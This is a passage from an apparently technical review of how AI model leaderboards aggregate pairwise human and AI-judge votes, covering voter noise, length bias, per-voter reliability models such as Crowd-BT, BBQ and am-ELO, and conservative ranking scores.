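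Experts agreed far more often in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where researchers compared long written answers to scientific questions. In a sample of 400 pairs, a second expert gave the same verdict as the first 82% of the time. Experts who judged their own pairs again after at least two weeks repeated their verdict 94% of the time. By the same rough calculation, output variation made up about four-fifths of the noise and momentary error about 2%.

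These voters were unusually alike, which must have helped. All had an hour of training, and the second expert came from a closely related field. Three of the authors also reviewed votes from the wider research community. Of the 133 votes they could assess, they judged 9% wrong and another 17% debatable. This kind of review finds votes that look odd to the reviewers, but it doesn't show whether the voter was careless or had different priorities.

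Other voters are much less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past questions, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants repeated 75 of these judgements three days later and preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time. If the two answers were equally good on average, momentary error accounted for 46% of the variance, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to three-quarters. The scoring also lowered the agreement rate, because it counted people as inconsistent if they switched to "about the same" the second time.

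The same data allow a small check of Thurstone's account of noise, in which a large judged gap is harder to reverse than a small one. With 46% momentary error, the formula predicts that people will repeat 75% of their strong preferences and 56% of their weak ones. The participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". If people had guessed on a fixed fraction of occasions, the two rates should have been about equal. The strength labels need careful interpretation, because one annotator in the video study marked 5% of preferences "much better" and another marked 63%.

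Ratings on a continuous scale show a similar lack of consensus. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate chatbot responses from 1 to 100, some in writing and some read aloud by a synthetic voice. With about nine raters per response, they estimated that differences between the responses accounted for 24% of the variance in ratings for text and 31% for audio. These shares measure the reliability of a single rating, and averaging over nine raters raised them to 0.74 and 0.81. The single-rater figures don't translate directly into ρ, because a rater who adds ten points to every score makes the ratings less reliable but still prefers the same response in each pair.

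Broukhim and colleagues also found that the preferred response often depended on whether people read or heard it. Average ratings from readers and from listeners favoured the same response for only 53 of 100 prompts, which is close to chance. An agreement rate measured on text is therefore weak evidence of how much voters agree when they judge speech, images or video.

Published agreement rates also depend on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges of research ideas contradicted each other 10.0% of the time, but they gave the same answer only 44.0% of the time when a tie counted as a separate answer. Older figures include 60% for music and 73 to 77% for text summaries, listed by Broukhim and colleagues, and 66% for Chatbot Arena and 81% for a controlled set of chatbot answers, cited in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). Li and colleagues report no repeated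 votes on the same images, so the make-up of K-Sort Arena's β is unknown.

### Tastes that voters share

Voters can agree because they share a bias rather than because they are right. If every voter likes long answers, two voters who see the same pair will both lean towards the longer one, and the calculations above will count this shared leaning as output variation. The bias doesn't harm the ranking when length varies at random from one output to the next. But some models write longer answers on nearly every prompt, which raises their average judged scores, and this bonus can't be distinguished from any other kind of capability using the votes.

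Zhao and colleagues compare estimates of the length effect across several arenas. For Chatbot Arena, the coefficient is 0.25 on the logistic scale per unit of normalised length difference. If two models are otherwise equal but one gives answers that are one unit longer, that model wins 56% of the votes, a lead of 43 points on the Elo scale. After 10,000 votes the standard error is half a percentage point, so the leaderboard will report with near certainty that the wordier model is better. More votes reduce σ but don't correct the shift in the estimate. A larger β would not help either, since it stretches the scale without changing the order of the models.

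Arenas can deal with a shared taste in three ways. The first, which is only sometimes possible, is to randomise whatever triggers it, such as the order of the responses. Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated the second response they saw more favourably. If each model comes second half the time, this preference adds noise but favours no model. Without randomisation, a preference for the first answer can skew the majority even after averaging many trials, as *The Coin Flip Judge?* points out for AI judges.

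Researchers can make other features equal before anyone votes. Zhao and colleagues told the models to write plain text and had another AI model clean up the formatting. Inbasekar and colleagues kept the vote buttons locked until both videos had loaded and played for ten seconds, so a slow connection could not count against a model.

Length is harder to equalise without rewriting the answers, so arenas correct for it afterwards. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added measures of style to the Bradley-Terry rule:

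$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. The fit estimates γ together with the capabilities. For length, z is based on the difference in token counts divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Other terms cover headings, bold type and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

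LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

Such corrections can remove too much. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and better, and a regression on observed votes can't show whether voters rewarded the length or the quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and propose randomised trials in which researchers would deliberately vary length. A correction also works only for features that someone has thought to measure. An image arena would need its own list, perhaps including gloss, saturation and sharpness. K-Sort Arena's formulas have no such terms.

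### Whether a shared taste is an error

Defenders of preference rankings can argue that favoring long or well-formatted answers is not an error, because capability in these models means how good the outputs are to the voters, and presentation is part of that. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang themselves write that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it." When critics questioned the fairness of its leaderboard, LMArena replied that its rankings "reflect millions of fresh, real human preferences", according to The Decoder.

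This is a good reply for tastes that voters would stand by. A person who finds text with headings easier to read has a real reason to prefer it, and a leaderboard that subtracts the effect of headings will be a worse guide to which models that person will enjoy using. On this view, bias depends on what a ranking is taken to measure, so the uncorrected ranking is biased as a measure of accuracy but not as a measure of appeal.

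The reply is weaker when voters treat a feature as a sign of something else. Zhao and colleagues compared the effect of citations on their own platform, SciArena, and on Search Arena, which tests models that search the web. On Search Arena, a citation helped an answer about as much when it was irrelevant to the claim (a coefficient of 0.27) as when it supported it (0.29). On SciArena, where the voters were researchers who could judge the sources, supporting citations helped (0.155) and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt about as much (−0.154). Search Arena users presumably also wanted claims with real support, so their votes seem not to have matched what they wanted.

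K-Sort Arena instructs voters to give half the weight to how well an image follows the prompt, so its early scores reflect the organisers' view of a good image as well as the experts' reactions. Members of the public might give more weight to beauty and produce a different ranking, even if neither group's votes contained any noise.

### Votes that express no preference

Coordinated votes also shift the estimate, and they can't be defended as differences in taste, because the people who cast them are not reporting what they think of the outputs. If 5% of the votes between two equal models always go to model A and the rest split evenly, A gets 52.5% of the total. This gives A a lead of 17 points on the Elo scale, which more votes will not remove as long as the proportion stays the same. Voters who click at random are less harmful because they favour neither of two equal models and only pull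 lopsided win rates towards one half.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how strategic voting could change rankings by adding simulated votes to more than 100,000 real ones from LMArena, covering 55 models. When strategic votes made up less than 2% of the total, many models rose by two or three places. With up to about 10%, some rose by as many as 20. The second to fourth places were harder to change than lower ones, partly because the models there had already been compared more often.

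Fleisig and colleagues studied Bradley-Terry rankings, and nobody has published the same test for K-Sort Arena. K-Sort Arena's update has no obvious protection against a campaign for one model, since it treats each vote as an independent judgement and reduces σ after every win or loss. Such a campaign would therefore raise the model's estimate and lower its σ. K-Sort Arena's image leaderboard was based on about 1,800 votes in September 2025, and 2% of that is only 36 votes.

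## Estimating a separate reliability for each voter

K-Sort Arena's update gives a careless visitor as much influence as an expert, because each β belongs to a model and no term represents the voter. An arena that records who cast each vote can compare a person's votes with everyone else's and give less weight to people who seem unreliable. Some researchers model unreliable voters by giving each voter their own noise level, while others assume that each voter sometimes answers without regard to the outputs. The two approaches give nearly the same results for close contests but very different results for upsets.

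### A noise level for each voter

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, keep Thurstone's account of judgement but divide the noise by a separate accuracy multiplier for each voter. If a is the multiplier of voter v, the rule for two outputs becomes

$$P(v \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a_v\,(\theta_A - \theta_B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right)$$

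Suppose a typical voter, with a multiplier of 1, prefers A 63% of the time. A voter with a multiplier of 2 has half the noise and prefers A 75% of the time, while one with a multiplier of 0.5 prefers A 57% of the time. A voter with a multiplier of zero picks at random, and one with a negative multiplier tends to pick the worse output, perhaps on purpose.

The multiplier scales all of β, including the output variation that voters can't control, so even a faultless voter's multiplier has an upper limit.

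The votes have to reveal the capabilities and the multipliers together, so Jin and colleagues alternate between them:

1. Start with equal scores for all items and a multiplier of 1 for every voter.
2. Move the scores a small step in the direction that makes the recorded votes more probable.
3. Shift all scores by the same amount so that they add up to zero.
4. Move the multipliers a small step in the same way, and repeat until nothing changes much.

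The starting point matters because reversing the sign of every score and every multiplier leaves the probability of the votes unchanged. The model therefore fits the votes equally well if voters are honest or if everyone votes backwards and the ranking is reversed. By starting every multiplier at 1, the method assumes that most voters are trustworthy.

*am-ELO* applies the same idea to Chatbot Arena, with the logistic curve in place of the normal one:

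$$P(v \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_v (R_A - R_B)}}$$

Jin and colleagues had already published this formula as a special case of their model. The fit adjusts all the ratings and multipliers step by step to make the votes as probable as possible. If S is the result of a vote and P is its forecast, each vote pushes the two kinds of number in proportion to

$$\text{rating of } A:\; a_v\,(S - P), \qquad\quad \text{multiplier of } v:\; (R_A - R_B)\,(S - P)$$

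The first expression is Elo's correction, scaled by the voter's multiplier. The second raises a voter's multiplier when they side with the higher-rated model more often than forecast and lowers it when they do so less often. Pairs with a wide gap in ratings affect the multiplier most.

After every step, am-ELO rescales the multipliers to add up to 1, which settles the direction of the ranking. Without this normalisation, two of five runs from random starting points produced one order and the other three produced its exact reverse.

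### Voters who sometimes guess

The guessing approach goes back to Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each voter a probability η of reporting the true preference and otherwise has the voter report the opposite. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, then

$$P(v \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \eta_v\, p + (1 - \eta_v)(1 - p)$$

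Votes from someone with η = 0.5 contain no information, so they have no effect on the fit. If η is close to zero, the fit counts each vote as evidence for the opposite preference.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, describe the unreliable voter as a guesser. In their method, BBQ, voter v follows the Bradley-Terry rule with probability q and otherwise flips a fair coin:

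$$P(v \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = q_v\, p + (1 - q_v)\,\tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is Crowd-BT's formula with η = (1 + q)/2, so a voter with q = 0.9 has η = 0.95. Because q can't fall below zero, BBQ can ignore a voter who always picks the worse output but can't use that voter's votes as evidence by reversing them.

The table compares a voter with twice the usual noise and a voter who guesses half the time.

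| Support for the better model among typical voters | Voter with a = 0.5 | Voter with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 75% | 63% | 63% |
| 90% | 75% | 70% |
| 99% | 91% | 75% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 75% |

A noisy voter makes fewer mistakes as the gap between two models widens, while the guesser still picks the worse model a quarter of the time even when the difference is obvious. The first pattern fits people who have trouble seeing small differences, and the second fits people who misclick or don't look. An arena that mostly pairs models of similar strength has almost no data to distinguish the two patterns.

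BBQ fits its formula with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating which votes were guesses and updating everything else. Each pass has three steps.

1. For every vote, calculate the probability that it was a real judgement. If p is now the forecast chance of the result that the voter reported, this weight is

$$w = \frac{q_v\, p}{q_v\, p + (1 - q_v)/2}$$

2. Update each voter's q. With Aczel and colleagues' settings, it becomes the sum of the voter's weights plus 9, divided by the number of votes plus 10. The prior thus acts like ten earlier votes, nine of which were real judgements.
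3. Update each model's worth by the method that Bradley used for the food tasters, but count each vote only in proportion to its weight and add a prior that keeps the worths from becoming extreme.

No pass of BBQ's fitting procedure can make the overall fit worse, and the procedure stops when no rating changes by more than one Elo point. The result may be only a local optimum. Crowd-BT also alternates between estimating scores and voter reliability, but it uses general-purpose optimisers, which don't guarantee that each pass will avoid worsening the fit.

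Chen and colleagues also give a version of Crowd-BT that updates after each vote. It keeps a bell curve for every item, as K-Sort Arena does, and adds a distribution over η for every voter. When item 1 wins, its estimate changes by

$$\hat\mu_1 = \mu_1 + \sigma_1^2\left(\frac{\bar\eta_v\, p}{\bar\eta_v\, p + (1-\bar\eta_v)(1-p)} - p\right)$$

where η̄ is the voter's estimated accuracy and p is the forecast at the current estimates. Between two equal items, a perfect voter moves the winner by 0.5σ², a voter who is right three times in four by 0.25σ², and a pure guesser not at all. K-Sort Arena could therefore have included a voter term without giving up its vote-by-vote updates.

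### What each model does with an implausible vote

In the earlier example, an established model wins from 20 points behind, a result with a forecast probability of about 0.05%. K-Sort Arena's rule gives the winner a large correction of 0.59 points. Using a personal noise level for each voter helps only a little. Even with this voter's noise set to twice the usual level, the winner would still gain 0.18 points.

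Guessing noise almost removes the effect. For a voter with q = 0.9, the weight of the vote is

$$w = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0005}{0.9 \times 0.0005 + 0.05} \approx 0.01$$

so the winner's gain shrinks from 0.59 points to about 0.005. The same voter's other votes keep most of their influence.

| Forecast chance of the result | Weight at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.15 |
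| 0.05% | 0.01 |

am-ELO's logistic curve limits how far an upset can move a rating, as Elo's does, but the misclick also damages the voter's own multiplier. Take someone who has judged 50 pairs in which typical voters favour the stronger model 90% of the time, and who has done exactly that. If this person then makes one misclick in favour of the 0.05% outsider, the best-fitting multiplier drops from 1 to 0.73. Under guessing noise, the best-fitting q drops from 1 to 0.87.

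When an arena updates its estimates one vote at a time, this protection can keep a wrong rating from being corrected. A model with a badly wrong rating and a small σ would keep producing upsets, and the system would treat nearly all of them as guesses. BBQ reduces this risk by refitting every vote on each pass, so consistent upsets can change the forecasts that made them look implausible.

An arena can model guessing noise without identifying its voters. It could apply one value of q to everybody, which would limit the harm from misclicks even if most visitors voted only once.

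### Which description fits real voters better

Two teams have compared the approaches on the same data, and each found its own approach slightly better. Chen and colleagues had 624 people judge which of two passages was harder to read, collecting 12,728 comparisons among 491 documents with known grade levels. At its best setting, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.6% for a model with a separate variance for each voter and 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry. In the vote-by-vote comparison, Crowd-BT scored 68.2% and TrueSkill 67.2%.

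Jin and colleagues reanalysed these comparisons and measured success by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Their logistic noise-scale model scored 0.376, compared with 0.374 for Crowd-BT and 0.347 for Bradley-Terry. They also asked 199 people which of two countries, from a set of 15, had more inhabitants. The taus, in the same order, were 0.790, 0.771 and 0.752. There were only 105 pairs of countries, and the three methods got 11, 12 and 13 of them wrong.

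The gain from modelling voters at all is clearer in simulations where voters differ widely in accuracy. Jin and colleagues simulated three accurate and six poor voters ranking 20 items. With about 300 votes from each voter, tau was 0.88 for plain Bradley-Terry and 0.96 for both Crowd-BT and the noise-scale model. When a third of the voters reported the opposite of what they saw, plain Bradley-Terry fell to 0.61, while the other two stayed near 0.97. But when all nine voters were equally accurate and cast only about 76 votes each, estimating separate reliabilities only added error, and plain Bradley-Terry did slightly better, at 0.82 against 0.81 and 0.80.

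### am-ELO on Chatbot Arena votes

am-ELO used an early release of Chatbot Arena data with 33,000 conversations from 13,000 internet addresses. Because people with few votes give unstable estimates, the analysis dropped everyone with fewer than 50. That left 42 voters, 20 models and 4,321 votes, so the method could rate about 0.3% of the voters and use 13% of the votes.

Personal multipliers slightly improved predictions for these frequent voters. The mean squared error fell from 0.1234 to 0.1208, and the AUC, the chance of ranking a random win above a random loss, rose from 0.750 to 0.758. These gains are about the size of the margins reported for each figure, roughly 0.003 for the squared error and 0.007 for the AUC.

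A second experiment corrupted the votes of up to half of the voters and checked how much the ranking changed. For three of the four kinds of corruption, am-ELO's ranking had about 30% as many inconsistencies as the ranking without voter multipliers. The fourth kind, which turned those voters' votes into ties, hardly affected any method. Nearly all the corrupted voters received negative multipliers. Flagging voters with negative multipliers scored 90% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, and a slightly higher cut-off raised the score to 95%.

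The planted voters were easier to detect than ordinary careless ones. Even the "random" corruption changed every win to either a tie or a win for the other model, with equal probability, which made these voters consistently contrary. Someone who really clicked at random would have a true multiplier of zero, so the estimate would be above zero about half the time.

### BBQ with careful and careless voters

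Aczel and colleagues collected votes on 28 image compression systems from a 2024 competition. Voters saw an original image and picked which of two compressed versions looked more like it. Fifty of the voters had passed tests of colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality, and 62 had not been screened. The team drew new samples of voters 10,000 times and counted how often each method put the leader of the competition's official leaderboard first.

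| Voters | Bayesian Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 unscreened | 24% | 32% | 61% |
| 50 screened | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| All 112 | 75% | 85% | 99% |

With unscreened voters, BBQ found the top system about twice as often as its rivals, but with screened voters there was almost no room for improvement. Screening helped more than any statistical method, since even plain Bradley-Terry with 50 screened voters beat BBQ with 62 unscreened ones. The choice of method hardly changed the order of the whole list, with taus of 0.837, 0.838 and 0.843 for the three methods on unscreened voters.

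BBQ's lead may not come entirely from spotting bad voters. In a check on all 112 voters, plain Bayesian Bradley-Terry found the top system 77% of the time with roughly the prior used in the main test. With a much stronger prior, which pulls the systems' scores closer together, it found the top system more than 99% of the time, though the overall order became slightly worse (tau fell from 0.92 to 0.90). On a smaller data set from another image study, the stronger prior raised the success rate from about 57% to 72%, still below BBQ's 77%. Aczel and colleagues don't report this check for the unscreened voters alone, where BBQ's advantage was largest.

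They also tested how often the methods find a difference between two equally good models. They ran 10,000 simulations with 50 votes per voter and counted how often the models' 99% intervals didn't overlap. The rate was close to 1% for BBQ and Crowd-BT, which the team considered correct, and about 0.1% for plain Bayesian Bradley-Terry. The 1% target is debatable, because two independent 99% intervals would fail to overlap only about 0.03% of the time. Every simulated vote was also equally likely to go to either model, so the test doesn't show how the intervals behave when careful and careless voters are mixed.

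Aczel and Theis then worked for Mabyduck, which sells rankings and voter-quality evaluation based on models of this kind. Mabyduck also paid for the compression study, which produced BBQ's largest gains. The paper discloses both facts, and the votes are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

### How many votes each voter must cast

Only votes between models of unequal strength help estimate a voter's reliability, because a careful judge and a random guesser each have a 50% chance of picking either of two equal models. In BBQ's formula, a vote between equal models has weight q, whichever model the voter chose.

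The table gives the approximate number of votes needed to flag 90% of guessers while wrongly flagging 5% of careful voters, if the models' capabilities are already known.

| Support for the stronger model among careful voters | To spot someone who always guesses | To spot someone who guesses half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 30 |
| 75% | 30 | 115 |
| 63% | 120 | 480 |

The pairings that reveal the most about the models therefore reveal the least about the voters. Chen and colleagues deal with this conflict by choosing the voter and the pair together. Their rule scores each possible question by how much the answer is expected to change the estimates, and it weights information about the voter five to ten times as heavily as information about the items. In simulations, ignoring voter quality gave quick gains at first but worse rankings later, because the system assigned many pairs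 to bad voters.

BBQ's prior makes its reliability estimates for new voters change slowly. Someone who clicks at random on pairs where the favourite should get 90% of the votes would typically have a q of 0.76 after 10 votes, 0.51 after 40 and 0.25 after 200. Aczel and colleagues' unscreened voters cast an average of 33 votes each. The team found that BBQ behaves much like plain Bradley-Terry when there are few voters or few votes from each.

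Public arenas rarely get that many votes per voter. Chatbot Arena's early voters cast fewer than three votes each on average. Even a visitor who chose the wrong side of a 90% pair in all three of their votes would keep a q of 0.79 under BBQ. Newer data may not allow any estimate. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that its Arena data does not identify voters, although one person may have cast several votes. Personal reliabilities are therefore practical for paid panels and for regular users who log in, but not for most casual visitors.

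### K-Sort Eval's check on an AI judge

In K-Sort Eval, Li and colleagues avoid the shortage of votes by using a single judge for each type of output, GPT-4o for images and Qwen-VL-Max for videos. Both are vision-language models, which take images and text as input. In each round, the judge ranks one output from the new model together with four that a human voter has already ranked.

The human ranking works as a built-in test. Li and colleagues calculate ρ, the rank correlation between the judge's order of the four old outputs and the human order, which runs from −1 to 1. They turn it into a weight and mix the usual posterior with the prior:

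$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5\rho}}, \qquad\quad P_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \lambda\, P(\theta \mid \text{ranking}) + (1 - \lambda)\, P(\theta)$$

If the judge agrees perfectly with the human, λ is 0.99 and the new model's estimate changes almost as much as usual. If their orders are exact opposites, λ is 0.007 and the estimate stays where it was.

If a judge sometimes guesses, producing rankings unrelated to capability, Bayes' rule gives exactly this mixture, with a weight of the same form as BBQ's. But BBQ's weight falls when a result is surprising, whereas Li and colleagues' weight depends only on how the judge ranks the four old outputs. Under Li and colleagues' method, a new model that is much better than expected can therefore rise quickly, as long as the judge ranks the old outputs well.

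The conversion from ρ to λ gives a weight of one half even to a judge whose ranking has no correlation with the human ranking. A judge that ranks at random also gets one half on average, because the weights for ρ and −ρ always add up to 1.

The printed formula for the new variance is also wrong. Li and colleagues treat the blend as if it were a weighted sum of two independent quantities:

$$\hat\sigma_c^2 = \lambda^2\hat\sigma^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\sigma^2$$

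The variance of a blend of two distributions is λσ̂² + (1 − λ)σ² plus a nonnegative term that depends on the distance between their means. If λ is one half and the ranking contains no information, the posterior equals the prior and the variance should stay the same, but the printed formula halves it. The formula can also reduce σ faster for a half-trusted judge than for a fully trusted one.

The published run counts suggest that the software doesn't follow the printed variance formula. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the 5 in the formula for λ with 1, which keeps λ between 0.27 and 0.73. The printed variance formula would then remove at least 39% of the variance each round, and σ would fall from TrueSkill's starting value to the stopping point of 0.75 in about ten rounds, but the paper reports 110.

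In K-Sort Eval's tests, the correction brought the scores closer to the human leaderboard, K-Sort Arena. For the image model FLUX.1-dev, the human score was 28.83, and K-Sort Eval gave 28.86 with the correction and 29.32 without it. For the video model CogVideoX-5b, the human score was 33.60, and K-Sort Eval gave 33.63 with the correction and 31.86 without it. More than 90% of evaluations needed fewer than 90 outputs from the new model. The test conditions were favourable, because the team chose its settings using FLUX.1-dev and compared the results with the same leaderboard it had used to decide which human rankings to keep.

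### Whether these methods treat minority taste as noise

These methods all estimate reliability from agreement with the ranking that the other voters produce or, in K-Sort Eval's case, with an earlier human vote, so a careful voter with unusual taste can look careless. *am-ELO* acknowledges that its multiplier mainly captures how well voters discriminate and how consistent they are with other voters.

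Aczel and colleagues found that BBQ's estimates of q correlate with how well voters agree with the final ranking, at 0.72 for unscreened voters, and take this as evidence that BBQ identifies reliable voters. But the formula raises q when votes match the forecasts, so some correlation would appear even if voters with low q simply had different preferences.

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how pooling votes can go wrong. Three people compare answers to a coding problem. Answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but has a fatal bug. An expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, while two generalists each prefer B to A 85% of the time. When their votes are pooled, A wins only 31% of the votes against B, and collecting more votes only makes B's lead more certain.

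Giving each voter a separate reliability makes the problem worse for the expert. If we hold the scores at the values that fit the generalists, the expert's best-fitting multiplier is about 0.38, compared with 1 for each generalist. A guessing model would put the expert's guessing rate at just over half of all votes, even though the expert has noticed the bug and never guesses.

Agreement with other voters is better evidence of reliability when the question has a right answer, as with country populations and grade levels, or comes close to having one, as with similarity to an original image. On such questions, if most voters do better than chance, someone who keeps disagreeing with them is probably wrong. Jin and colleagues chose populations for their own data set, explaining that film rankings would be subject to personal preferences.

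Voters' opinions of generated images and videos vary much more. The annotators in the video study by Inbasekar and colleagues had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.27, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team attributed the low agreement to the subjectivity of the task.

If capability means how good outputs are on average to all the voters, giving a minority's votes less weight changes what the ranking measures. Suppose 60% of voters choose model A over model B six times in ten, and the other 40% choose A only two times in ten. With equal weights, B wins 56% of the votes. If the minority's votes count a third as much because it disagreed with the majority on other models, A wins 53% of the weighted vote.

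Yu and colleagues propose separating weak judgement from different judgement. In the simplest version of their model, the log-odds that voter v prefers A to B are

$$g_v\,(\mu_A - \mu_B) + u_v\,(d_A - d_B)$$

Here μ is an output's consensus score, and g is the voter's sensitivity to that consensus. d is the output's position on a scale that divides the voters, and u is the strength and direction of voter v's response to that position. In the coding example, all three people have the same g, but u is positive for the expert and negative for the generalists. B still ranks first in the consensus because the consensus is an average over the panel, and two of its three members are generalists. But the fit also gives the expert's own ranking, with A first, so a reader who cares about correct code can use that instead.

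The model requires more estimates for each voter, and its standard form works only if each voter's own comparisons link all the outputs. It therefore suits a fixed panel whose members each judge many pairs, such as a group of AI judges, better than an arena whose visitors cast only a few votes.

### K-Sort Eval's filter on human votes

The majority problem is most visible in K-Sort Eval, for which Li and colleagues kept a human vote from K-Sort Arena only if its rank correlation with the overall leaderboard exceeded 0.75. They argue that the leaderboard is robust enough to serve as the standard, and that the filter removes both errors and votes that reflect "inherent subjective differences among individuals". After this filter and another for harmful prompts, the final set contained 500 image rankings, from more than 1,800 votes, and 300 video rankings, from more than 700. The correlation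 filter did not change K-Sort Arena's own leaderboard.

The threshold is so strict that only four of the 24 possible orders of four outputs pass. These are the leaderboard's own order and the three that swap one pair of neighbours in it. If the four models were equally good, the filter would discard five out of six honest rankings.

The filter discards many honest rankings even when the leaderboard is right and the models differ. If four models have worths of 4, 3, 2 and 1 under the Plackett-Luce rule, only 41% of honest rankings would pass. The best model beats the second best 57% of the time in the full set of votes, but 72% of the time in the filtered set, where it never loses to the weakest. The filter therefore makes human opinion look much more unanimous than it is, and the AI judge gains weight by matching the filtered rankings.

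An arena can screen for carelessness without penalising taste if it tests voters only on pairs where nearly everyone agrees. Chen and colleagues suggest using pairs that more than ten people have judged with at least 90% agreement. Someone who often fails on such pairs is probably voting carelessly, while a voter with unusual taste can pass them and still disagree with the majority on all other pairs. In their simulations, a few test pairs with known answers also corrected reversed rankings. When voters were right only a third of the time on average, Crowd-BT ordered 11% of item pairs correctly if it started with every voter rated as reliable, and 90% if it started with ratings based on each voter's answers to five test pairs.

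## Turning uncertain estimates into leaderboard positions

However an arena weights its votes, it ends up with two numbers for each model, an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ, and readers want a single order. K-Sort Arena sorts its models by a conservative score:

$$S_i = \mu_i - \eta\,\sigma_i$$

Li and colleagues typically set η to 3. If the posterior is an accurate bell curve, a model's capability has about a 1 in 740 chance of lying below its score. On TrueSkill's scale, a model without votes starts at 25 − 3 × 8.33, which is zero, and its score rises as σ falls.

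Suppose model A has μ = 30 and σ = 0.5, and newcomer B has μ = 31 and σ = 1.5. If the score is μ − 3σ, A scores 28.5 and B scores 26.5, so A ranks higher. But B has a 74% chance of being the better model, since Φ(1/√(0.5² + 1.5²)) = 0.74. If B's estimate stayed at 31, it would overtake A once its σ fell to 0.83. That would take about 55 more pairwise votes against evenly matched opponents on TrueSkill's scale.

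The table adds C, an established model a little weaker than A, and D, which has no votes yet.

| Model | μ | σ | μ − 3σ | 95% interval | Chance of being the best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.5 | 28.5 | 29.0 to 31.0 | 19% |
| B | 31 | 1.5 | 26.5 | 28.1 to 33.9 | 58% |
| C | 28.2 | 0.5 | 26.7 | 27.2 to 29.2 | below 1% |
| D | 25 | 8.33 | 0 | 8.7 to 41.3 | 23% |

B ranks behind C as well, although it has a 96% chance of being better than C.

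### Lucky newcomers and little-tested models

The penalty is meant to keep a model from reaching the top on a few lucky votes. The prior already corrects for some of that luck by pulling the estimate μ towards 25. If the prior and the noise level are right, B's 74% chance already accounts for the possibility that its votes were lucky, and someone choosing one model to use should pick B.

The case for the penalty is that these assumptions can be wrong. The prior treats every entry as an independent draw from a wide range of capabilities, and a developer who enters ten near-copies of one model violates this. If all ten have a capability of 28 and a σ of 1.5, the luckiest will have an estimate of about 30.3, enough to rank above A on μ alone. Its conservative score would be only 25.8. The risk is real, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing and selective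 score reporting on Chatbot Arena.

The score ranks good new models too low at first, and how far too low depends on their rivals. The level of confidence needed to rank one model above another also varies. At its present σ, B needs an estimate above 33 to pass A, and by then it would have a 97% chance of being better. But two models with the same σ rank in order of their estimates, even if the leader has only a 51% chance of being better.

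Li and colleagues also use the conservative score in matchmaking, where they aim to pair models of similar strength. C is closer to B than A is on that score, although B's estimate is 1 point from A's and 2.8 points from C's.

These scores assume that σ is right. If B's true uncertainty is 1.5 but the system reports 0.75, B scores 28.75 and takes first place. The chance that its capability lies below its score is then 6.7% instead of 0.13%. Because K-Sort Arena's formulas double-count the pairs in a ranking, true errors can be about 29% larger than σ, and subtracting 3σ then removes only 2.3 true standard deviations. If σ were too small by the same factor for every model, a larger η would fix it. When the factor differs between models, no single η corrects every score, and the models with the most understated σ move up the leaderboard.

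### Intervals and probabilities instead of a penalty

An arena can also sort by the estimate and print the uncertainty beside it. NVIDIA's *Arena*, a tool for comparing outputs such as captions and videos, shows a Glicko-2 rating with a 95% interval calculated from the rating deviation. In the example, B would come first with an interval almost six points wide, and readers could decide whether to trust that ranking.

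Someone choosing between two models needs the probability that one is better than the other. A leaderboard of 45 models has 990 such pairs, so these probabilities fit better in a lookup table than in a ranking. The probability of being best gives one number per model, but it favours models about which little is known, whereas the conservative score penalises them. In the table, the untested D is more likely to be best than A, even though A has a 73% chance of being better than D.

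*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for AI agents that operate a computer, which reports several of these measures together. It draws a score for each agent at random from that agent's bell curve, ranks the agents, and repeats this 2,000 times. It then reports the middle 95% of each agent's positions and how often the agent came first. In an illustrative example with five agents and 211 votes, the leader has a rating of 1140 and comes first in 97.3% of draws. The runner-up, rated 1050, can place anywhere from first to third.

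The draws ignore correlations between the agents' scores. Kovuru and Jannu expect this to make the bands too wide, if anything, but in their example it slightly overstates the leader's chance of being ahead of the runner-up. The method measures scores relative to the average of the field, so an error that raises one agent's score lowers the others'. Allowing for this reduces the leader's chance to about 96%. The effect shrinks as the number of competitors grows.

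### Bradley-Terry also has two levels

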